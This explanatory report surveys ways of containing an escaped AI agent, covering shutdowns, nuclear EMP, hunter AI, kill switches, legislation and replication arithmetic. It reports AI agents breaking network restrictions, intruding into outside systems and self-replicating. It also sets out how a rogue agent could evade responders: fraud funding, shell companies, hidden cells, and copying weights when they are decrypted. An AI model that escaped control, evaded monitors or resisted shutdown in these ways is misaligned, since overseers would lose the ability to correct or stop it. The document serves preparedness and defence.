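The governments were able to shut down their countries' internet because a few companies controlled most of the connections and obeyed orders. In Egypt, the main providers withdrew their routes within half an hour. No government has that authority over the world's carriers.

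The surviving connections were of little use for moving a large model. Egyptians who dialled a foreign provider could get at most 56 kilobits per second. At that speed, the example model would take nearly five years to transfer, but a 1,000-word message would take less than a second. Iran's shutdown would have been much less effective against an agent already in the country, because copies on the national network could have kept exchanging data with each other.

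These shutdowns were also easier than one aimed at a capable agent would be. Most of the people affected had no warning and depended on ordinary phone and internet companies. An agent that expected a shutdown could set up other connections in advance and might be able to reconfigure network equipment during the shutdown.

### Nuclear explosions in space

A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) is a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion at the edge of space or above. Gamma rays from the explosion knock electrons out of air molecules, and the Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, which makes them emit a powerful radio pulse. The aim of using a HEMP against a rogue agent would be to destroy the electronics the agent runs on.

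The pulse has three parts. The first, called E1, is over in about a microsecond and does the most damage to electronics. The second resembles the effects of lightning. The third, E3, lasts much longer and can damage electricity grids by driving currents through long power lines. Vermeer concentrates on E1. Wires and other conductors pick it up like an antenna, so longer ones collect more energy. At the usual benchmark for peak strength, 50,000 volts per metre, a conductor one centimetre long receives

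50,000 V/m × 0.01 m = 500 V

An electromagnetic pulse that induces 500 volts in a conductor can destroy small components. A windowless building with metal walls would cut the field to a tenth, and the voltage to 50. Concrete and masonry give less protection, but still a significant amount. Some data centres also have special shielding, which is why *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) suggests that even these extreme measures might be insufficient.

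The number of explosions needed is another problem. To produce the peak field on the ground, a warhead generally has to explode less than 100 kilometres up. The pulse can then cover more than a million square kilometres, but only about 100,000 square kilometres receive more than three-quarters of the peak field. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land. If the United States wanted to cover a tenth of that with a strong field, it would need

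15,000,000 km² ÷ 100,000 km² = 150 explosions

Covering the contiguous United States alone would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Vermeer derived the area each explosion would cover from a chart in a 2010 report on the power grid, so the areas are rough. The true number of explosions could well be higher, because the areas would have to overlap to leave no gaps. If the areas were circles, the overlap would add about a fifth and bring the total to around 180. The explosions would also have to be spaced out over time, since the atmosphere needs to recover after each one. Nobody knows how long that takes, but any delay would give the agent a chance to react.

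The United States has roughly 1,700 deployed warheads, which is probably enough, but it is less clear whether enough of them have suitable designs and delivery systems. Vermeer treats having enough suitable weapons as one of four assumptions behind the plan. Another is that the pulse would do enough damage to the hardware. In 1962 an American test called Starfish Prime detonated a 1.4-megaton warhead 400 kilometres above the Pacific. The pulse put out about 300 street lights in Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometres away, and radiation from the explosion later disabled several satellites. But modern electronics are very different from those of 1962, and Vermeer sees no practical way to settle the question without setting off another pulse.

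He also assumes that the attack would harm the agent more than it harmed people's ability to fight back. If the agent had shielded machines or backups, it might recover while its opponents had no power, telephones or computers. Other nuclear powers would also have to believe that they were not under attack. Without advance warning and a credible explanation, the launches would look like the start of a nuclear war, and those countries might respond with their own weapons.

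Vermeer concludes that HEMP may not be a viable option, mainly because all four assumptions are so unlikely to be true at once. There are also few cases where it would be both necessary and practical. If responders know which data centres the agent is using, they can cut the power or the cables with far less damage, and if they don't, they may need more than a hundred nuclear explosions and still miss some copies. Damage to the grid might not stop the agent immediately either. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

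### Using AI against the agent

The third option is to use software against the agent. Vermeer describes two kinds. The first is "digital vermin", an idea he credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist. These programs would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up processing power and memory, leaving less for the agent. They would need to break into computers, stay there and change their own code quickly enough to keep the agent from removing them.

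Large models would be vulnerable to vermin because they need so much memory. The example model nearly fills a server with eight chips, so it could not load at its normal size if vermin had already taken more than 7% of the memory. But the agent could use a compressed version of itself, or delete the vermin before loading. Vermeer is unsure whether vermin could compete with a powerful agent. Vermin would also take computing power away from the machines' legitimate users.

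The second kind, "hunter/killer AI", would search for copies of the agent and remove them. It is the only one of Vermeer's options aimed directly at eradicating the agent. It would need to be able to break into computers and defeat an opponent that adapts to it, while remaining under human control or reliably sharing human goals.

Those requirements may be incompatible. A hunter that waited for human approval before every step would probably be too slow, but one that could spread and act without permission would closely resemble the agent it was hunting. Vermeer considers using a separate AI system to supervise the hunter, but restrictions strict enough to control the hunter could also prevent it from defeating the agent. If the hunter had a kill switch, the agent might discover it and use it to turn the hunter off. Vermeer treats a kill switch as optional for vermin, since stopping the agent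 might matter more than cleaning up afterwards.

The defenders' main advantage is again computing power, because a government could give the hunter whole data centres. Vermeer thinks this might make up for the restrictions on the hunter, if more computing power makes an AI system more capable. Extra computing power would plausibly help with tasks such as analysing the agent's code or looking for its copies. It helps less once the hunter reaches a machine the agent already controls, especially if the connection back to the data centre is slow or cut off.

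Older, simpler programs give some idea of the difficulties of using one program to remove another. In August 2003 somebody released Welchia, a worm that broke into Windows computers, deleted another worm called Blaster and tried to install the update that would keep Blaster out. Although its creator meant well, Welchia caused much the same trouble as Blaster. It generated so much traffic while looking for more computers that it disrupted networks, including those of Air Canada and the US Navy.

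The FBI had more success with a narrower approach. In January 2025 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had removed PlugX, a Chinese spying program, from about 4,200 computers in the United States. French investigators had gained access to a server that controlled PlugX, and the FBI, with court approval, sent the program's built-in command to delete itself. An escaped agent is unlikely to have such a command, and its copies would also be in many countries where an American warrant has no force.

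Removing the copies one by one might not be enough. Nicolas Papernot, a computer security researcher at the University of Toronto, says in NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?* that stopping an AI-driven worm would mean interrupting every copy simultaneously, "device by device by device". Otherwise, surviving copies could reinfect the cleaned machines. It would also be hard to confirm that no copies remained. According to Barnett, nobody has worked out how to verify that all copies of a model's weights have been deleted, even when the developer says it has deleted them.

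### Which measure to use first

Vermeer does not think any of the three options would be enough alone and suggests using them in layers. AI tools could attack the agent first. An internet shutdown could then limit its ability to spread and coordinate, with HEMP as a last resort. *How to kill a rogue AI* notes that this is also roughly the order of increasing damage to everyone else.

Gruetzemacher wants responders to first cut off the networks and computers that the agent depends on, because hunters and vermin cannot do that immediately. These tools would be more useful afterward, for removing surviving copies before the authorities restored normal service. This order makes more sense for an agent that is spreading quickly, since it can keep making copies while responders hunt it on an open network. However, a shutdown would also keep the hunters from reaching infected machines, so responders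 would have to install them beforehand, carry them to each site or reconnect small parts of the network one at a time.

According to Gruetzemacher, keeping the networks disconnected indefinitely, or replacing the network and computing equipment before restoring service, would almost certainly deal with any remaining copies of the agent. He doubts that any government would do this unless the agent had already caused damage close to the scale of an existential catastrophe. The agent might stay hidden in the meantime, and people would be strongly tempted to turn everything back on.

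Other experts also favour several layers of protection over a single switch. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says in NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help* that emergency overrides at different points could deal with some problems, but not all. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that even a successful shutdown may not undo an agent's effects if people or other systems have already acted on its output.

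Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to defeat an agent that has spread worldwide, although AI tools seem somewhat more promising than an internet shutdown or electromagnetic pulse. Vermeer therefore considers it especially important to prevent an escape, and adds that planning and coordination before a crisis could make other responses possible.

Vermeer's first conclusion depends heavily on his decision to consider only what the United States could do alone and at short notice, which ruled out measures that needed prior agreement from other countries or companies. His paper therefore gives strong reasons not to rely on a last-minute global shutdown, but it is much less informative about what carriers, data centres and governments could do together under a plan agreed in advance. He expects quick local, regional and national action to work better than a single global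 measure, if the partners have prepared for it.

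## Preparing before an escape instead of relying on a response

Vermeer and many other researchers conclude that, because the available responses are weak, most of the effort should come before an escape. They disagree about what that effort should be. Some want to stop companies from building systems that people might lose control of. Others assume that an agent will eventually escape and want to harden society so that it can reach and damage less. A government could do both, and either way it would need emergency plans, working shutdown systems and backups.

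### MIRI's proposal for an international halt

The fullest plan for prevention is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers can develop it safely, which might take decades. They estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, so they want the halt to cover every country.

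The agreement would limit the number of calculations, or FLOP, used to train a new model. Nobody could use more than 10²⁴, and any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Companies could keep running the models they already had.

Governments can enforce these limits only if they know where the chips are. They would look for existing chips through sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections, and would track new ones as they left the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or chips of equal power, outside a monitored site. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored sites to check whether the chips were training new models or running existing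 ones.

Scher and colleagues designed this to stop superintelligence, but it would also leave an escaped agent fewer places to run. Large data centres would have inspectors on site. Elsewhere, the agent would be confined to small sites, though it could still run within the 16-chip limit. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, enough for one copy of the trillion-parameter example model. Sixteen H200s, which calculate no faster but have more memory, could hold two. To run 1,000 copies, the agent would therefore need at least 500 such sites, and their owners might well notice that someone else was using their expensive hardware.

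The agent would also find it hard to train a stronger successor. At half their rated speed, 16 H100s would take about four years to perform 10²⁴ calculations. The controls are weaker in monitored data centres, where running a copy of the agent without training it looks like permitted use. To catch that copy, inspectors would have to check which model the chips were running as well as whether they were training one.

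Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up useful AI, surrender the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, risk exposing secrets to inspectors, and create some openings for authoritarian rule. They also concede that the political will does not exist. Whether the plan is worth these drawbacks depends mostly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. They consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, but someone who put it at 0.1% might think the plan sacrifices too much.

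### Safeguards that cleverness cannot beat

People who favour hardening want safeguards that do not depend on halting the agent. Vermeer and his RAND colleague Chad Heitzenrater argued in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* (2025) that such safeguards are feasible, because some limits apply to any intelligence. No AI system can receive a radio signal through a properly sealed metal enclosure, send more data than a line can carry, or realistically guess a good encryption key. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so an attacker making 10³⁰ guesses a second, far more than all the world's computers could manage, would need more than 10³⁹ years to try them all.

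That leaves the people who know the key. Vermeer and Heitzenrater treat persuasion as uncertain. An AI may talk one guard into breaking the rules, but it cannot count on doing so, and a system that needs several people to act together gives it several chances to fail. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of persuading any one person. Its chance of persuading four in a row is

0.3⁴ ≈ 0.8%

This assumes that the four decisions are independent, which they will not be if one forged order from a trusted superior convinces everybody. The risk also grows with the number of targets. If 1,000 sites each relied on four people, the agent would almost certainly get into at least one site. With ten people at each site, the chance of it getting into any of them would fall to about 0.6%, but few organisations could work that way.

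Critics of hardening point out that human attackers have already beaten most of these safeguards. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant that had no internet connection, probably after somebody carried it in on a USB stick. Metal enclosures and encryption fail if a person opens the door or gives away the key, and even a very slow line can carry a short, harmful command. The systems to secure include nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, food and water supplies, power stations and a growing number of driverless cars. Securing them all could take years, which is too long if AI improves quickly, and would not help against a weapon based on undiscovered science. Governments are also unlikely to pay for the work while many officials and experts still doubt the danger.

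Hardening is still worth trying because, as some of the critics accept, it works whoever built the AI and whatever its purpose. It would protect people from an escaped agent, one that a criminal or hostile state had released, or an open-weight model stripped of its safety training. Making one company's models safe does not protect people from other companies' models. A government could start by reducing the number of people with access to dangerous weapons and vital infrastructure, and by requiring more of those who keep access to approve each use.

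The objections are stronger against the claim that existing safeguards could hold off a superintelligence than against hardening in general. Stuxnet took a highly skilled team, widely believed to be American and Israeli, years to develop. An air gap (the absence of any network connection) would still stop or delay a much less capable agent, the kind more likely to escape in the near future.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, applies the idea of resilience to rivalry between states. Frelinger and Mueller fear that a race to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, could lead to conflict if each side believes that the winner will dominate the other for good. They want the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient and to develop ways of countering an enemy's AI-enabled military forces. The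 strategy draws on the Cold War, when weapons that could survive a first strike, such as missile submarines, gave both superpowers less reason to attack first. Unlike MIRI, they do not want to restrict the pace of AI progress, and they do not aim to win the race either. Infrastructure that recovers quickly would also help against an escaped agent.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), another RAND report, found three gaps in existing emergency planning: there is no consensus on the warning signs, developers' own tests get little independent checking, and companies' safety frameworks set no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. Ordinary security tools such as firewalls may not be enough, and containment may fail if an AI system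 gains control of significant resources before anybody notices.

Their recommendations include an agreed definition of loss of control, better tracking of compute, compulsory reporting, protection for whistleblowers, and escalation procedures that developers practise regularly.

The missing threshold mattered within a year. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need to stop the suspicious ExploitGym run. On 20 September, an agent in training got round the company's network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. A monitor detected this after about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run went on for about two and a half hours, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. A 1-gigabit line could have carried the whole example model in that time, although the channel this agent found was far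 too narrow to do so.

OpenAI then found similar cases whose severity its monitor had underrated. In some of them, the agent had reached the outside but failed to get the information it was looking for, and this had been mistaken for a failure to reach the outside at all.

In both June and September, somebody had the warning in time and did not act on it. A better detector would probably have helped less than a plan that named the person who could order a stop, the evidence they needed, and a deputy in case they did not answer.

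### What a developer's kill switch can reach

OpenAI has since made stopping much faster. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system the company announced on 9 November 2026 for its research computers. Every job has an identification number, and each time the job needs output from a model, the inference engine (the software that runs the model on the accelerators) checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. After a stop order, Control Room denies every further request, so the model produces nothing more for that job.

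OpenAI's Control Room takes at most 35 seconds to stop a model. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* attributes the delay to a cache, a temporary store of recent permissions that helps the system handle the number of requests. If Control Room fails, the engines refuse all requests. An automatic monitor can also order a stop without waiting for a person, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

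In 35 seconds, a 10-gigabit line can carry about 44 gigabytes, or 4% of the example model. The time before the stop order matters more, and that depends on the monitor. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in, but this claim was made afterwards and is hard to prove. Anthropic published less favorable results for its own monitor, which was tested in ten trials of 40 specially designed simulated attacks. It never caught 20 of the attacks and caught only eight every time, Axios reports.

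Control Room works because OpenAI operates the inference engines, and the lock is in that software. Other software can run the weights without contacting Control Room. If an agent had copied its weights to somebody else's server, a stop order would end its jobs at OpenAI but leave the outside copy running. OpenAI continually checks for models running outside the system, but it can only check machines it has access to.

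A stop order would still work on an agent that had copied its surrounding software but not its weights. A developer could encrypt the stored weights so that a stolen file was useless without the key. But the weights have to be decrypted for use, and an agent that had broken into the machines running them might copy them at that point. Licensed chips would avoid this problem because the lock would be in the hardware, wherever the chips were.

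### Two bills in Congress

OpenAI built Control Room voluntarily and could abandon it. Two bills in the U.S. House of Representatives would make parts of this preparation a legal duty. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, concerns shutdown. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), from Moran alone, concerns early warning.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
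|---|---|---|
| Department in charge | Homeland Security | Commerce |
| Who must comply | Companies that offer outsiders a system whose development took over $100 million of computing, and that earned at least $500 million from it the year before | Developers of models above capability or other thresholds that the department would set |
| Main duty | Keep the ability to stop the system, and obey emergency orders | Report dangerous behaviour and capabilities, stolen weights and near misses |
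| Deadline for reports | 15 days | 7 days, or less if serious harm is imminent or under way |
| Maximum daily penalty | $2 million, or $20 million for defying an emergency order | $2 million |

Under the Kill Switch Act, the Homeland Security secretary could order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system after certain incidents, such as the system sabotaging its own shutdown, gaining unauthorised access to its weights, or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself, because the government would have no direct access to its servers. The order could not stop a copy on someone else's machine, but the company would have to preserve the weights and activity records, which investigators could use to recognise copies elsewhere.

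The bill might not have applied to the attack that prompted it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems available to outsiders. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that the company never intended to release. A lawyer could argue that breaking into a real company no longer counted as testing, because the bill defines red-teaming (adversarial testing) as requiring a controlled environment. But the bill would still not have covered the prototype unless the department had used its power to widen the definitions.

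Moran's bill suits such cases better because its thresholds could cover unreleased models. Developers would have to report a model's attempts to copy out its own weights, as well as incidents in which only luck prevented harm. The government could not use a report in enforcement action against the company that filed it, which removes one reason for keeping quiet. The seven-day reporting deadline is far too long for containment, so the faster deadline for imminent harm would matter most.

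OpenAI's record shows why a deadline would be useful. It made the Hugging Face case public one day after connecting its agents with the attack. Another of its agents got into an Australian health-services portal without permission on 18 June. OpenAI found this on 11 August but didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, 30 days later, according to Mediafax. If the bill had been in force and had covered the model, the US Commerce Department would have had a report by 18 August, though Australia would still have had to rely on the United States to pass it on.

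Neither bill was law in early December 2026. The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wanted it passed before Congress ended on 3 January, after which he would have to start again. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) records that Moran's bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee in June. Lau and colleagues report that in November the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, was still calling for mandatory incident reporting and for the government to have the power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

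### Working by hand and without the internet

The Kill Switch Act would also have the department consider requiring companies to move services that depend on a suspect system to a backup or an earlier version. That would help a hospital whose AI software had to be shut down, but it would not be enough if the agent, or the response to it, had disabled the hospital's network.

Manual controls can make a large difference. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers restored it within about six hours by driving to substations and operating the switches by hand. This worked because the switches still had manual controls and the staff knew how to use them. A utility might save money by giving up that capability.

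When Ireland's health service shut down its computers after a ransomware attack in May 2021, hospitals went back to paper and cancelled many appointments. Restoring the systems took about four months. Hospitals can stay open using paper, but at a much lower capacity, so managers need to decide beforehand which services come first.

Responders also need a way to reach each other if the internet is down or the agent may be reading their messages. Shortwave radio works over long distances without a network, and CISA already runs a shortwave programme for emergencies. However, anyone can listen to an unencrypted broadcast, and an AI can imitate a colleague's voice. Printed contact lists and code words agreed face to face are cheap protection against that.

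### Costs, neglect and agents already loose

Even modest preparation has drawbacks. Spare equipment and trained staff sit idle most of the time, and an automatic stop ends harmless jobs whenever the monitor is wrong. A shutdown system can also become a target. Because OpenAI's engines reject all requests when Control Room fails, an attacker who disabled it could halt the company's research. Companies that trust their off switch may also take greater risks with dangerous models, which would cancel some of the benefit.

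Neglect is probably the bigger problem. A company pays for all of its precautions, but most of the benefit goes to people who will never know they were in danger. So far, both companies and politicians have mostly acted after something went wrong. OpenAI adopted its 30-minute rule after the Hugging Face attack, and Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. Legislation then moves slowly even with support from both parties. Eleven AI bills cleared the House Science Committee in July 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Preparing after each incident works tolerably well if the early incidents are mild, as those of 2026 mostly were, but it fails if the first real escape is also the worst.

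Preventing the next escape does nothing about an agent that is already loose, or about open weights that thousands of people have downloaded. If governments agreed to a halt after the escape, it could still keep the agent from training a stronger successor. Inspectors searching for the world's chips would also find some of the agent's hiding places, but the search would take months or years, and the agent could keep moving in the meantime.

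## Can the copies be found faster than they spread?

An agent can keep copying itself during a search, so isolating machines and policing the agent both depend on removing copies faster than new ones appear. A search for chips can take months because chips do not multiply. A small calculation shows how the rates of removal and copying interact, using illustrative numbers because nobody has measured either rate for an escaped agent.

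Suppose the number of copies grows by a share g each day, and responders then remove a share r of the total. After one day, N copies have become

N × (1 + g) × (1 − r)

The number falls only if (1 + g) × (1 − r) is below 1, which is the same as

r > g / (1 + g)

If the number of copies grows by 20% a day, responders have to remove more than 16.7% of them every day for their number to fall. If they remove 30% a day, 1,000 copies fall below one in about 40 days. If they remove 10%, the number still grows by 8% a day and doubles about every nine days.

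| Growth per day | Doubling time if nobody removes copies | Daily removal needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 days | More than 4.8% |
| 20% | 3.8 days | More than 16.7% |
| 50% | 1.7 days | More than 33.3% |
| 100% | 1 day | More than 50% |

The removal rate depends partly on how long it takes to find a copy. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with the intrusion at Hugging Face. If copies survive that long on average, responders are removing about 11% a day, which is too slow when the number of copies grows by 20% a day. Starting late does less damage than removing copies slowly. Nine days without any removal would multiply the copies by about five, but if responders then removed 30% a day, the delay would add only about nine days to the clean-up.

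Growth could be far faster than the table assumes, at least for a while. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory test on deliberately vulnerable servers in which a chain of three successive copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy. If every copy made another every 54 minutes, one copy would become more than 100 million in a day. No removal effort could keep up with that, but the agent would run out of suitable servers within hours, so it is more useful to ask how many it could reach before then.

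### Copies that nobody can remove

The calculation so far assumes that responders can reach every copy. Suppose instead that 50 of the 1,000 are in a refuge, such as a country that refuses to act. With 20% growth and 30% removal elsewhere, the other 950 copies would be gone after 40 days, but the 50 would have grown to about 73,000 if hardware set no limit.

The available hardware would limit the number of copies. At eight accelerators each, 73,000 copies of the trillion-parameter example model would need about 584,000 accelerators, roughly as many as Huawei reportedly shipped in China in the first half of 2026, and no host could overlook use on that scale. A refuge with 4,000 available accelerators would be full at 500 copies, which the agent would reach in 13 days.

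A full refuge can keep sending copies out. Suppose its 500 copies place 100 new ones elsewhere each day. If responders removed 30% a day, the number outside would settle at about 440. If they also blocked 90% of the copies leaving the refuge, it would settle at about 44. Responders would not eradicate the agent in either case, but cutting the refuge's fast connections would contain it much better than working harder everywhere else.

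Scarce hardware also helps responders outside the refuge, because an agent that struggles to find available servers spreads more slowly. If the number of copies grows by 5% a day instead of 20%, responders need to remove only 4.8% of them each day, rather than 16.7%, to stop the growth. Chip registries and customer checks would therefore help by making servers harder to get, even if they never located a copy.

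### METR's argument that agents could keep ahead

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published by METR in November 2024, was the first detailed argument that rogue agents might spread faster than they could be found. It assumed that people had lost control of some capable agents through theft, a leak or the release of a model's weights. METR then considered whether a lack of money, a lack of hardware or action by the authorities would stop the agents' numbers from growing.

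METR considered whether agents could fund themselves through business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals impersonate a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment. It estimated that agents would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they took 5% of that market. It thought they could get hardware by using shell companies to get past basic customer checks, and also by buying gaming cards, which it estimated at about a tenth of the computing power available for running models. After consulting specialists, METR concluded that agents spread over many small clusters could probably keep most of them hidden from the authorities if they used known anonymity methods competently. It found no decisive barrier to large-scale replication.

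The 5% is an assumption, not a forecast. At $2.50 per accelerator per hour, an eight-chip server costs about $175,000 a year to rent, so an income of $200 million would pay for roughly 1,100 copies of the example model. That would be a serious criminal organisation, but small beside the legitimate AI industry. At about ten kilowatts a server, the copies would draw some 11 megawatts. Agents could hide that much demand by dividing it among hundreds of sites, though each site would need a building, an electricity contract and somebody to install the machines. The same income would pay for many more copies of a smaller model.

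The assumption about the authorities is harder to test. One argument in its favour is that the agent could split into dozens or hundreds of cells, each with its own security, so that finding one would not expose the rest. Police and armies have rarely eliminated insurgent groups or hacker networks of that kind completely, even with enormous resources. The counterargument is that most accelerators belong to people who would cooperate with a search, and that sellers would take increasing care over new chips once the danger was obvious. Unlike an insurgency, which can recruit from the population around it, the agent would depend on hardware that it cannot manufacture and that becomes outdated within a few years.

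METR said it was not prioritizing this threat model because it was unsure how much the number of copies matters. A few agents might do great harm without multiplying, by stealing weapons or influencing important people. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) sets the broader aim of assessing the near-term risk of losing control of frontier AI across the industry. AI companies have also given replication lower priority. Air and colleagues recount that Anthropic once treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, downgraded it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from its safeguard thresholds in 2026. They also report that OpenAI moved replication to a research category, where it no longer delays a release.

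Others doubted that agents were competent enough to replicate autonomously. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites a METR measurement that GPT-5, released in August 2025, succeeded half the time at software tasks that take a person 2 hours and 17 minutes, far short of the weeks-long tasks thought necessary for replication. That was a good reply at the time, but the models of late 2026 can handle considerably longer tasks, so the argument now rests more on hardware and less on competence.

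*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how copies that a company believes it has retired may keep running as a "shadow population", still traceable to the company but unsupervised. Responders who start with the company's own list would have the wrong count and would not be looking for those copies.

### What happened to Conficker, PlugX and Mozi

The only real record of large clean-ups comes from malware. Conficker, a worm that spread among Windows computers from November 2008, is one of the best-measured cases. In early 2009 Microsoft, internet registries and security researchers formed a working group and took over the web addresses that infected machines contacted for instructions. This mostly cut the worm off from its makers, but the machines stayed infected and the worm kept spreading. According to eWeek, the group was tracking more than 7 million infected internet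 addresses on 28 October 2009.

Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, tracked the Conficker worm in 62 countries. Infections peaked around the end of 2010, nearly two years after the coordinated response began. Six years after it began, nearly a million machines were still infected. In the median country, the number of infected machines fell by 37% a year, or about 0.13% a day, net of new infections. At that rate, a million infections would take about 30 years to fall to one.

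Several countries ran national centres that told people about infections and helped them clean their computers. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that these countries did better than the others. Some internet providers may have decided that contacting customers about Conficker was not worth the cost, since nobody was controlling the worm. Infections seem to have peaked when Conficker ran out of vulnerable machines, not when anyone defeated it. This supports the idea that the supply of hosts can matter more than the speed of the response.

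The removal of PlugX, the Chinese spying program, was more deliberate. Courthouse News reports that in September 2023 the French company Sekoia discovered the server that controlled it. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) counted more than 2.5 million internet addresses contacting the server over six months, but only about 90,000 to 100,000 on any one day. The gap shows that addresses are a poor measure of infections, since one computer can use many addresses over time.

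The FBI needed nine warrants to delete PlugX malware from about 4,258 American computers and networks, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. The first warrant was issued in August 2024 and the last expired on 3 January 2025. Schneier on Security's *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* (2025) notes that at least 45,000 American IP addresses had contacted the malware's server since September 2023. Dividing one number by the other would not give a success rate.

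Sekoia built a website in a week that let other countries select networks and send them the deletion command. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for data on their infections, 22 expressed interest in removing them and ten did so. The campaign sent the command to 5,539 addresses, about 6% of the number seen on an ordinary day. Even in countries that took part, it could not reach every copy, since SecurityWeek points out that PlugX would survive on unplugged flash drives and on computers without a network connection. An agent's weights, if stored offline, would survive a search in the same way.

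Mozi is the most worrying of the three precedents. It infects routers, video recorders and similar devices, which pass the program and commands directly to one another, so there is no central server to seize. In late 2023 someone, perhaps its makers or the Chinese authorities, sent out a program that replaced Mozi and shut it down. Nearly two years later, *MoZombie* (Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen) still found an average of 12,501 infected hosts a day, close to estimates from before the shutdown.

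The median observed infection lasted only 10.4 hours, yet the number of infected devices stayed stable because devices caught Mozi as fast as they lost it. Some of that turnover is probably the same devices being reinfected, since each new infection gets a new identifier. In terms of the calculation above, r was very high and g matched it. Removing a copy therefore achieves little unless responders also close the security hole it came through. Newly connected devices can also undo their work. One Pakistani network went from four infected addresses to 1,014, and Mohammed and colleagues suspect that old, insecure devices had joined it.

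Only 83 devices in the Mozi botnet, about 0.02% of the network, stayed active throughout the study, but 71% of the others had one of them in their contact lists. Removing those 83 might disrupt Mozi more than removing thousands of ordinary devices. A rogue agent's copies might also depend on a few long-lived machines, but a capable agent would have good reason to avoid this.

### Why an agent is not a worm

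Copies of the example model should be removed much faster than the 0.13% a day of the Conficker clean-up, as long as the copies are large and their hosts did not agree to run them. Each copy takes over an eight-chip server that somebody bought or rented for several hundred thousand dollars and expects to use. The owner or renter has a strong reason to investigate when the server slows down, and the staff to do it. Most owners of Conficker-infected computers did not know about the infection, and the owner of an infected router may never look at it again.

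An agent would have an advantage over Mozi because it could adapt. Mozi survives even though its makers have abandoned it and it still tries old security flaws, the newest from 2022. An agent could look for new flaws, change its behaviour after each removal and warn its other copies. Conficker is a small example of what an active opponent can do. In March 2009, mistakes by the working group let Conficker's makers reach some of the infected machines and install a new version. This version generated 50,000 possible addresses a day instead of 250, which gave the working group far more to block, and it could also get updates from other infected machines.

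A model that needs a large server has few possible hosts, and this advantage for defenders probably outweighs the agent's ability to adapt. That would change if a capable model could run on a single gaming graphics card, because the agent would then have nearly as many possible hosts as a worm and would still be able to learn.

### Finding a copy from what its hardware does

Responders can follow an agent's payments and accounts, or look for hardware that is doing something unexpected. Power use is one clue, because an accelerator draws current in different patterns for different calculations. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) used a current probe on a single Nvidia H200 to record 930 five-second traces from 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. A classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models it had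 not seen. The paper also tested four ways of disguising training as inference. For each disguise, it used a detector hardened against only the other three, and for three of the four disguises the detector still caught at least 99% of the training.

This would be valuable against an agent that was training a successor. But a copy that is only running does inference, as does a customer-service chatbot. The experiment did not test whether those two can be told apart, which is a harder task. Errors would also add up, as they do in account screening. At a 3% error rate, 3,000 of 100,000 accelerators would be mislabeled at any moment, though repeated recordings would correct some of the errors.

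Measuring a whole building's power would be easier than attaching a probe to every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) develops a way to detect the rhythm of a large training run in the site's total power draw, using a meter that the operator does not control. The paper uses simulated power traces, so the method still needs a trial at a real data centre, and it too is designed to detect training.

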